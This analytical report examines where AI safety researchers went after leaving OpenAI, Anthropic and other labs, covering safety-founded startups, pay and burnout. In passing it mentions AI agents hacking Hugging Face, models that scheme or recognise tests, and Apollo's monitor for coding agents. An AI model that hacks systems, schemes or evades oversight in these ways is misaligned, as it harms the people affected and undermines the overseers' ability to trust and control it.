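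This is one former employee's rough count, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on long-term safety. He left out OpenAI employees who worked on the safety of its current products. A company spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record, but Goldman quotes no competing figure.

Kokotajlo's estimate also doesn't cover where people went. Goldman names ten who had left: Leike, Sutskever, the co-founder John Schulman, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Leike and Wu were doing safety research at Anthropic when last traced. Sutskever went to a startup, as did Schulman after a few months at Anthropic.

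### The authors of one Superalignment paper

Another way to follow the Superalignment team is to start from a paper's author list, which wasn't drawn up with departures in mind. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) had 12 authors and was a joint project of the team's generalization group. It studied how to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher, the problem that Wen's team later gave to AI agents.

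| Author | Latest position traced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic, alignment research (2024) | Safety work |
| Jeff Wu | Anthropic, interpretability (2026) | Safety work |
| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, reasoning (early 2024) | Capabilities work |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, his own startup (2026) | Hard to classify |
| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left OpenAI by August 2024 | Unknown |
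| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar | None after the paper | Unknown |

At least five of the 12 (42%) had left OpenAI by August 2024, which is close to Kokotajlo's figure for the larger group. But only four have a known position after their time on the team, so the number still in safety work could be anywhere from two, if the other eight have all left it, to ten, if none has. Some of those eight authors may still be doing safety research at OpenAI. The sample is also small and unusual, since it covers one project and includes both leaders of the team.

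Izmailov's move is the easiest to miss because he changed jobs within OpenAI, before the Superalignment team ended. When the team presented the paper at a public event, his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Virtual Event* already listed reasoning as his current work and Superalignment as his past work. This counts as capabilities work because teaching a model to reason through hard problems mainly makes it more capable, although the biography also listed alignment among his interests.

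After the team was dissolved, Anthropic took up the team's research question in Wen's study. A company that dissolves a team can lose a line of research even if researchers elsewhere continue it.

### When a team ends but its members stay

The end of a team is sometimes mainly a change in who manages its researchers, though it can look like a loss of researchers. According to Kokotajlo, some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI joined other teams where they could work on similar projects.

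OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is an even weaker example of lost research, because it existed mainly to promote the company's mission to the public and its own staff, not to do technical alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", to study how the world will change in response to AI. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson said that the other members were doing similar work in their new posts but couldn't say where those posts were, so nobody outside the company can check whether the work continued.

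By contrast, the first two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, stopped leading safety work but stayed at the company. Aleksander Mądry, the first head, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year and became an intern on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI spread preparedness work over several teams. A count of resignations would include neither man. Candela's new job was product development, which fits the capabilities category imperfectly, but better than any other.

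In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again. Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that all safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who was taking a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change to staff by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products.

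Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. It may have made safety staff more influential, as Chen hoped, or made it harder for them to object to their own manager's plans. Either way, a researcher who tests models for deception is still doing safety work under a new manager, so the change in reporting lines is not evidence of attrition unless it also changed the work people did.

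The leaders' departure is a clearer loss. Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, had run safety systems since 2024, and had worked on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities. Achiam left the same week after nine years researching safety at the company. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). None of the reports gives their next jobs. Heidecke's interim replacement, Saachi Jain, had already led safety teams at OpenAI, so the company still had some experienced people to promote.

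### People who took their safety work elsewhere

The simplest case of a researcher changing employers is Leike, who led a team at OpenAI until he left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic's alignment effort. He continued to do alignment research with access to frontier models. Fortune (2024) presented Anthropic as the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about how seriously other companies took safety.

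Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left their labs in the late summer of 2026. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both were moving into independent safety research. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that he is joining METR.

Benton's skills should carry over well to METR. At Anthropic he helped test whether models can recognise good safety research, and METR's work includes judging what models can do and how dangerous they are. He gives up an insider's access, because an outside evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show, but he can work on holding several companies to account instead of making one of them safer.

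Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. His letter explained little about why he was leaving. He should be counted as untraced rather than as a loss to capabilities work, because where he went next is unknown.

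Geoffrey Irving has left three safety teams but still works on AI safety, so a count of resignations would overstate the field's loss of researchers. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became chief scientist. In the summer of 2026, 80,000 Hours introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit research organisation.

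Resolution launched under the name Sequent. Irving founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team and four people from the nonprofit Timaeus, including the MATS alumnus Jesse Hoogland. More researchers from both groups are joining them. They want to find reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it, whereas most labs test systems after training. They study how people can supervise systems smarter than themselves, and they use mathematics to study how neural networks learn. They also plan to automate much of the research.

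The move keeps these people in safety work, but the British government has lost some of its most experienced alignment staff. Their team at AISI had been running a £30 million programme of alignment research. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers available to start other organisations. They don't initially intend to hire people who need much mentoring. If the senior staff they recruit would otherwise have supervised newcomers, the field could gain research now but have fewer trained researchers later.

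However, the founders expect researchers with different methods to make faster progress in one organisation than in several small ones. They argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have very few exchanges before then. This is plausible, but Resolution is too new to have tested it.

Safety researchers also move into the AI companies, which lists of leavers don't show. OpenAI hired Tomek Korbak, who had worked on alignment techniques at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI gained three experienced people after the losses of 2024, but the organisations that had employed them each lost one.

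OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni at about the start of October 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three reply that they acted within the working norms of the time, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. Whoever is right, they had not lost interest in safety. Their letter doesn't establish where they will work next.

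Their careers also show that colleagues at different employers can still work together. Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a joint paper on reading AI models' written reasoning before taking their latest jobs at OpenAI. Korbak was later OpenAI's technical contact for METR, Benton's next employer, when METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face.

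### People who moved towards capabilities work

Schulman's case shows how much the answer depends on when someone checks. He left OpenAI in August 2024, announcing that he was joining Anthropic to deepen his focus on alignment. He said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to funding alignment research. A survey that autumn would have recorded him as an alignment researcher who had changed employers.

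John Schulman left Anthropic five months after joining, to work at the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). The company, later named Thinking Machines Lab, had not announced what it would make, and Schulman's role there was unclear. His work may have included safety, but the announcement did not establish this, so it is safest to leave him unclassified.

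Lilian Weng was OpenAI's head of safety systems, the post Heidecke later held, until she left in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati and others. In July 2026 she stepped down, saying that the job was harming her health. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that OpenAI confirmed within days that she was coming back to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones.

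OpenAI's former head of safety returned to the company to work on recursive self-improvement, so a tally of employers would miss that the alignment field had lost her to capabilities. The main aim of that work is more capable AI, and her safety background doesn't make it safety work. Her move may still help safety, because AI systems that can do research may also speed up alignment research, and she may notice dangers that her new colleagues miss. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) also confirms her return, but treats it as a story about founders who abandon their investors.

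Sutskever is harder to classify. The name of his startup, Safe Superintelligence, combines a safety goal with a capabilities goal, and his classification depends on how the company divides its effort between them. He and Schulman therefore stay in a separate group until there is better evidence about their work.

None of the people traced has left AI entirely. This probably reflects news coverage as well as their choices, since the press covers well-known researchers who join a rival but rarely those who leave to teach physics.

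### How much of the exodus was a loss to the field?

The table covers 26 people named above who did technical safety work or led safety teams and have left those posts since 2024. It includes the AISI researchers and people who moved within OpenAI. Weng appears under her first move, to another employer, but is categorized by her current work.

| Present or latest known work | Left for another employer, or left with no known job | Moved within OpenAI |
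|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 7 | 0 |
| Capabilities or product work | 1 | 3 |
| Startups that are hard to classify | 2 | 0 |
| Work outside AI | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 13 | 0 |

Of the ten people who left their employer and whose later job is known, seven still work in safety. None of the three who moved within OpenAI do. This suggests that a count of resignations would overstate how many people the field lost through departures and miss those it lost through internal transfers.

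The numbers are much too small and uneven to treat as rates. Three of the seven moved together from AISI to Resolution, and among the five traced people who left OpenAI, only Leike and Wu are clearly in safety work. The internal transfers are skewed the other way, toward moves out of safety work, because Mądry and Candela were prominent enough for their moves to make the news, while the researchers whom OpenAI reassigned to similar safety projects remain unnamed.

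Kokotajlo's estimate gives a better sense of scale for the 2024 exodus. If about 14 of 30 people left, Leike and Wu account for two who are known to have stayed in safety work, and Schulman and Sutskever for two who are hard to classify. That leaves ten untraced. If the 16 who remained at OpenAI kept doing safety work, then:

| Assumption about the ten untraced leavers | Still in safety work, of 30 | Lost or hard to classify |
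|---|---|---|
| All left safety work | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) |
| Half left | 23 (77%) | 7 (23%) |
| None left | 28 (93%) | 2 (7%) |

OpenAI lost about 47% of the group in every row. Even in the worst row, the field lost somewhat less than the company did, and in the middle row half of the people who left only changed employers. The middle row is the most reasonable guess because Anthropic was hiring for the same kind of research and several of those who left had spent years on it, but the evidence is also compatible with the other two rows.

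The assumption about the remaining 16 may also be too generous. If three of them had moved to reasoning work, as Izmailov and Mądry did, the middle row would fall from 77% to 67% even with no further resignations. A company could easily check this, because its records show which project each person works on.

Hiring can restore a company's safety headcount faster than the field's. Olson counted roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, though probably using a much broader definition than Kokotajlo did for his figure of 16. When OpenAI hires a fellowship graduate, the field may gain a researcher, but hiring someone like Balesni from Apollo enlarges OpenAI's safety team without changing the number of people doing safety work.

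## Do companies founded by safety researchers add to safety or to capabilities?

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, by the programme's own count. Some of these organisations still do safety work, while others changed direction as they looked for money and customers.

MATS has defined the 10% in different ways. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, it counted alumni who graduated before 2025 and co-founded "active" start-ups in AI safety or security. In its next call, it gave "around 10%" for alumni in general. Kidd used the same figure for people who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include someone who set up a group inside an existing lab.

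Ten percent of the 446 people who had taken part by early 2026 is about 45, or fewer if the figure covers only older alumni. The number of organisations is lower, since co-founders share a company. The figure also counts only active start-ups, so it can't show how often founders fail. MATS named Atla AI as an example in the autumn call and dropped the example a few months later without giving a reason.

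### Six organisations founded by MATS alumni

The later call names six examples, which now differ widely in what they do.

| Organisation | Legal form | What it makes | Who uses it or pays for it | Current aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, formerly nonprofit | Tests of AI models, and software that monitors coding agents | AI companies, security teams and some donors | Reducing extreme risks from AI |
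| Timaeus | Nonprofit | Research on how networks learn | No customers | Scientific progress on alignment |
| Simplex | Team within the Astera Institute | A theory of how networks represent the world | Astera | Understanding intelligence, partly for safety |
| Theorem | Venture-funded company | Software that proves code correct | AI labs, chip designers and other engineering teams | Cheaper oversight of AI-written code |
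| Leap Labs | For-profit company | Software that finds patterns in scientific data | Research teams, starting with agriculture and materials | Faster scientific discovery |
| Workshop Labs | Start-up that joined Thinking Machines | Models aligned with their individual users | Its models' users | Absorbed into its new owner's |

Timaeus has changed least. It was still hiring for alignment research in January 2026, according to its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, although some of its leaders have since helped found Resolution. Timaeus sells nothing, so any contribution to capabilities would come from its findings. Understanding how a network acquires its abilities may also help people train a stronger one, and Timaeus acknowledged a capabilities risk in its founding announcement.

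Simplex depends on an organisation that also wants to build powerful AI. The job Simplex advertised in March in *Research Scientist* (2026) was at Astera, a research institute with an endowment of more than $3 billion. Simplex leads the safety part of an Astera programme that also includes engineering artificial general intelligence. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to that effort over the coming decade. Astera argues in *AI Safety* that some paths to advanced AI are probably safer than others, and that finding out which could shift the whole field. Simplex's researchers do safety work, but their findings could also help colleagues who do capabilities work.

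Apollo Research kept its aim when it changed its legal form. It studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors for a separate product team, while donors continue to support its policy work and some of its research.

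By May, Apollo was offering Watcher, which blocks a coding agent's undesirable actions as they happen and lets engineers study past failures. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also describes a shift in its research from testing today's models towards working out whether future ones will scheme. This research is harder to sell than a monitoring tool, so the new investors don't seem to have pushed out less commercial work so far. Watcher may also lead companies to use more coding agents, because they can trust them further, but it doesn't make the agents more capable.

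Theorem's product is more clearly a mix of safety and capabilities work. It uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Engineers used to write these proofs by hand, often eight lines of proof for each line of code. Theorem trains AI models to write them. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that the four-person company raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. Its co-founder Jason Gross argues that without much cheaper oversight "we will end up deploying systems we don't control".

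One customer gave Theorem a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed and leaked memory. Theorem's system produced 16,000 lines of new code, designed to run 100 times as fast, and the customer used it without reviewing it by hand. The customer had better grounds for trusting the code than a quick human review would have given. But the same tool removes a delay that limits how much AI-written code a company can use, which makes AI coding systems more valuable. Theorem therefore counts as mixed work, though its founders say they built it for safety.

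Leap Labs changed its customers and its purpose. At launch, it planned to build general interpretability tools and put them "in the pipeline of every leading AI lab". It wanted to slow down potentially dangerous general systems by exposing their flaws, and called scientific progress a "side quest". By 2025, according to its entry in a start-up contest at the AI Conference, it was pitching to research teams in crop biology and materials science. It had 11 scientific collaborations and was negotiating its first industry pilot.

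*Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes how Leap Labs' product trains a model on a scientist's data and then uses interpretability to extract patterns the scientist may have missed. The founders' skills carried over well, but the company applied them to plant roots and weather models instead of AI safety. Leap Labs' *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls faster discovery the "real promise of AI". The harm is probably small, since a narrow tool for biologists does little to speed up general AI. AI safety lost the work these people would have done, though it has regained some because Leap's former chief scientist, Zohreh Shams, is now a research manager at MATS.

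Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs to build AI models that serve their individual users, so that automation would not leave ordinary people powerless. Workshop Labs then joined Thinking Machines Lab, where both founders now work, according to MATS and to MATS's *Rudolf Laine*. Thinking Machines trains general models and wants to make AI "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company emphasises how easily customers can adapt Inkling and doesn't present it as the strongest model available.

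The founders may still be pursuing their original idea, since a customisable model could give users more control. MATS also lists both under a policy and forecasting stream named after them, which suggests that they mentor newcomers. But the company they work at does pretraining, so a count of safety start-ups should no longer include Workshop Labs.

Three of the six therefore still do safety work, one does mixed work, and two have moved to other aims. MATS picked these six as its examples, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the 10%. According to MATS, other alumni founders have built quite different things, such as an automated tool that attacks AI models to expose their weaknesses and an organisation that brings diplomats together with safety experts.

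### Anthropic

Anthropic is by far the largest company founded by safety researchers. Former OpenAI employees started it in 2021 with safety as the stated aim. It now employs many of the field's alignment researchers and trains newcomers through its fellowship, but it also competes to build the most capable models.

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on capabilities as well as safety before they started the company. Four of the seven had co-written a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. One of the four, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had also co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic's later capabilities work largely continued what these founders had been doing.

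**Critics argue that Anthropic's founders sped up the race.** One critic in the safety community writes that they "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some of his colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. GPT-3 then drew other companies' attention to large language models. Critics say the founders then started a competitor that could survive only by raising more money and selling stronger models.

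Much of this happened before 2021, so it counts against the founders' decisions at OpenAI, not the founding of Anthropic. The charge also doesn't fit Anthropic's first years well. The company had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI set off the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT that autumn.

The charge fits better from 2023 onwards. That April, news leaked that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, which would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. In July it was the first company to offer a chatbot that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that operates a web browser. The critics concede that none of these products went far beyond the state of the art,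 but each gave rivals something to match.

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's plans. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan is trying to speed up capabilities, whatever its founders intended in 2021.

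Anthropic's finances also give it a reason to make its models more capable. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so even the lower figure equals about six years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet such commitments only if customers spend much more on its models, and they are likely to do so only if the models keep improving.

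None of this measures how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists. OpenAI and Google would have competed without Anthropic, and some of its engineers would have worked for them. The critics' estimate that development sped up by at least a few years is a guess about OpenAI's effect, not Anthropic's.

One argument for these companies is that safety needs a frontier lab. In 2023 Anthropic defended its capabilities work by saying that this work "generates and improves on the models that we investigate". The company also hoped to influence its competitors. Amodei told Time that he wanted the whole industry to reach a point where "everyone can be the good guy".

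The argument that alignment research needs access to frontier models is partly right. Jack Lindsey's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests required changing the model's internal activity, which an outsider usually can't do with a frontier lab's latest model. But plenty of alignment research doesn't need such access. Nick Cammarata's audit of neurons, for example, used a model that anyone can download.

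Apollo's record is a more direct test, since it doesn't train frontier models. Working with the labs, it found that during frontier training a model can start to reason at length about how people oversee it, and that models seem better aligned when they do. Safety researchers therefore need access to a frontier model but don't always need to own one. Apollo still wants deeper and more lasting access than it has, which evaluators stationed inside the companies could provide. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept such evaluators. If other labs do the same, the research argument for founding a new frontier lab will weaken, though it would still matter that at least one lab was willing to accept them first.

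Influence is harder to assess. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Paul Christiano, who had joined Anthropic's oversight trust a month earlier, argued that such policies could reduce risk substantially and make good regulation more likely. He also warned that they were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them.

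Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That may be sensible, since a lab that stops alone loses both its customers and its influence. It also means that rivals have at least as much influence over Anthropic's pace as Anthropic has over their safety standards. The S-1 was written to sell shares, so it isn't a full guide to what Anthropic's managers would do in an emergency, and Mowshowitz thinks the company used it to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

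On this evidence, Anthropic is a capabilities company with an unusually strong safety organisation inside it. People who join its alignment teams do safety work, and some of it would be difficult elsewhere. Whether the company as a whole makes AI safer depends on how much harm its capabilities work does, which nobody has measured well. But a founder can't cite Anthropic's safety research as proof that another frontier lab would help, because the benefits of having a lab that studies its own models and gives evaluators access come largely from the first one to do it, while each new competitor adds to the pressure on all the others.

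### Mechanize

Some founders from the wider AI safety community do not claim to be doing safety work. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the research group Epoch AI and launched Mechanize in April 2025, with the stated goal of automating all work. They set out to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise ordinary computer tasks and receive a score, and to sell these to AI developers for training. This is capabilities work, because it is meant to make the agents better at the tasks.

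After the launch, many people objected to the goal of replacing human workers. Some people in the safety community felt that Epoch's research, partly funded by donors worried about AI risk, had contributed to a business that speeds up AI. The founders replied that automation would create enormous wealth and raise living standards, and that people could live on income other than wages. They have also argued that full automation is coming whichever company builds it.

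The reply about wealth addresses whether automation is good, but not whether automating sooner is safe. The reply about inevitability also weakens the one about wealth. If someone else would automate the same work anyway, Mechanize can take credit only for bringing the wealth forward. It must then also accept blame for bringing the dangers forward and leaving less time for alignment research.

Epoch is a forecasting group that collects data on AI models and computing power and estimates where the trends lead. The former staff who founded Mechanize know a great deal about what drives AI progress, but they had not trained as alignment researchers, so they don't belong in a count of alignment researchers lost to capabilities work. Their company does show that knowledge gathered partly to help people prepare for AI can be just as useful to those who want to build it faster.

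### Four tests for a new company

A founder's stated motive is a poor guide to whether a company will add to safety or to capabilities, since Leap Labs and Anthropic both began with safety as a declared aim. The answers to four questions about a new company are more informative.

| Question | Answer that points to safety | Answer that points to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What does it sell? | A way to find or stop dangerous behaviour | A model, or material for training a stronger one |
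| Who buys it? | People who would bear the cost of a failure | Developers who want higher scores |
| What would its staff otherwise do? | Capabilities work, or work outside AI | Safety work |
| Who controls its direction after it raises money? | People with the power to refuse a profitable change of aim | People free to change the aim whenever it pays |

**What it sells.** It helps to ask what a customer could do with the product besides make AI safer. A security team can use Watcher to stop an agent that leaks passwords, but the product wouldn't by itself make the agent better at programming. Theorem's software could do both, because a program that reliably distinguishes correct code from incorrect code can catch an agent's mistakes, and a developer could also use it to score the agent during training. Mechanize's simulated workplaces are designed for training. When a product has two uses,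 the company will tend to focus on the one that customers will pay more for, since most of the revenue is likely to come from it.

Customers decide which improvements a company makes. Leap wanted to serve AI labs, but its early partners were scientists, and it became a science company. Apollo evaluates the models of companies that it also wants as partners and customers, which gives it a reason to soften bad news. Income from donors and from firms that use AI agents but don't build them makes Apollo less dependent on any one lab.

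**What its staff would otherwise do.** A company can do good safety work and still leave the field with less of it, if it hires people from better safety jobs. A rough measure is:

Safety researchers gained = staff × (share of the company's work that is safety work − share of staff who would otherwise do safety work)

Suppose a hypothetical company has 20 employees and spends half its effort on safety. If a quarter of the staff would otherwise have done safety work, the safety field gains the equivalent of five researchers. If three-quarters would have, it loses five. This calculation assumes everyone is equally productive and leaves out any harm from the company's other work.

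The answer also depends on the job market. In an early hiring round, Apollo had more good applicants than it could employ, and judged that they could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations. A founder who hires such applicants adds to the field, but one who hires away the few people able to supervise them may not, even if her company works only on safety.

Board votes matter more than legal form in determining who controls a company's direction, since Apollo and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. He has one of the three current votes, and two mission directors would have two votes on a six-seat board. They can object to a change of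 aim, but the other directors can outvote them, and Apollo has not announced a veto for them.

Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to guard its mission. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Because the founders have this control, outside investors can't easily force Anthropic to abandon safety, but nobody outside the company can easily hold the founders to it either.

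The need for money can shape a company well before it has a board. Luthien, a safety nonprofit, decided to become a public benefit corporation partly because grants arrived too slowly and partly because the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profit companies. It expects to put products into use faster as a company, and it may be right, but it took on the need to earn money before it had shown that anyone would pay for safety.

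## Why do researchers leave safety work, and what keeps them?

Safety researchers who publicly explain why they resigned mostly say that they can do more good elsewhere, and many of them continue in safety work. They rarely mention money, though it probably influences some of them. Newcomers seem more likely to leave because they can't find a permanent job.

No fellowship or lab appears to have published a study of why its people left. Researchers give reasons in resignation letters, but they may leave out anything that would embarrass them or a former employer. Salaries and contract lengths suggest why people might leave, but we can only infer whether they led to any particular departure.

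### Pay

Five job advertisements show what a researcher can earn in different kinds of work: METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*; OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*; and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. Anthropic posted the alignment and post-training advertisements in March 2026. The other three are undated.

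| Employer | Job | Kind of work | Salary per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | Running evaluations | Safety | $286,000–$503,000 |
| OpenAI | Reducing severe risks from new models | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a product | Mixed | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |

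A nonprofit can evidently match the salaries that labs pay safety researchers. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base pay competitive with the top AI labs, but the benefits it lists don't include equity, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer on top of salary. Now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, its equity could be worth far more than any difference in salary. METR is unusually well known, and smaller nonprofits may not be able to pay as much.

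Anthropic advertises the same salary range for alignment and post-training researchers. The range for pretraining starts at the same salary, but its top is $350,000 higher, so the financial incentive to switch is greatest for senior people. The gap seems to have grown. In undated advertisements that are probably older, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for alignment work and $340,000 to $425,000 for what appears to be the same pretraining job. The difference between the midpoints was $55,000 then and is $175,000 now. Some of the increase may come from opening the pretraining job to more senior candidates.

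For the highest-paid researchers, individual deals matter more than salaries. Epoch AI's rough estimates are $50,000 a year for a postdoc, $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier lab and more than $30 million for a star.

Axios reports that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Others fear that AI will soon do their work and want to earn as much as they can before then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission. But the article covers leading AI researchers in general. None of the safety researchers whose stated reasons appear here gave pay as a reason for leaving, so the effect of pay on safety researchers is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

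For someone at the start of a career, the largest pay gap is between temporary and permanent work. MATS's stipend of $6,400 a month comes to $76,800 over a full year, and the lowest salary for Anthropic's alignment job is more than four times that.

### Too few permanent jobs

One MATS alumnus wrote in the programme's 2024 survey that they had applied for years to every AI safety job that fitted their constraints, had begun to doubt that they would make a difference, and found that "working with short term grants is too stressful". MATS doesn't report whether this person left safety work. The pressures on them were connected, because the lack of a job led to short grants, and years of both weakened their belief that the work was worthwhile.

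The field has many temporary places for its size. In a comment on a post about mental health in AI safety, Bene cites a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. AI safety organisations had only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since many fellowships are short or part-time and some people do several, but existing organisations could not employ most of these fellows.

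Bene compares early careers in the field to postdocs, which also involve moving from one fixed-term post to the next, though postdocs usually have funding for years rather than months. On this view, a retention rate of 80% may partly reflect people moving between temporary positions, who count as retained until their funding runs out.

Repeated applications can drive out good people even when each one is likely to succeed. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for its extension. If researchers had to pass three such selections in a row, with an 80% chance each time, only about 51% would get through. A single selection for a three-year post, at the same acceptance rate, would keep 80%. Rejected researchers can apply elsewhere, but applying takes time away from research.

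More money would only partly remove the bottleneck, because the employers MATS interviewed lacked supervisors for juniors even when they had funding. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them. A funder who pays for another fellowship but not for supervisors afterwards may mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs.

### Computing power and disbanded teams

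When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he explained publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. An alignment researcher who can't run experiments loses much of the advantage of working at a frontier lab.

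Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI, left later that year after the company dissolved her team, AGI Readiness. She told colleagues that she could pursue safe and beneficial AI more effectively from outside, and that she saw no place at the company for the kind of work she had been doing.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for attacks that expose weaknesses in AI systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because he felt Google was getting in the way of his research. He also considered academia and starting a nonprofit. He chose Anthropic partly because he does his best work by building things himself, and partly because the choice was easy to reverse. He could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else, but he would have had to stay at a nonprofit or university for two or three years to be fair to donors and colleagues.

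All three left an employer that was obstructing their work, and none had lost interest in it. Losing researchers this way therefore seems to hurt the company more than the field, at least when they are well known and other employers want them. A junior researcher whose team disappears may find it easier to accept whatever job the company offers next, including one in capabilities.

### Burnout

The best-known figures on burnout come from a 2026 survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes they consider important. Spencer Greenberg, whose organisation Clearer Thinking ran it, described the results to 80,000 Hours:

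| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
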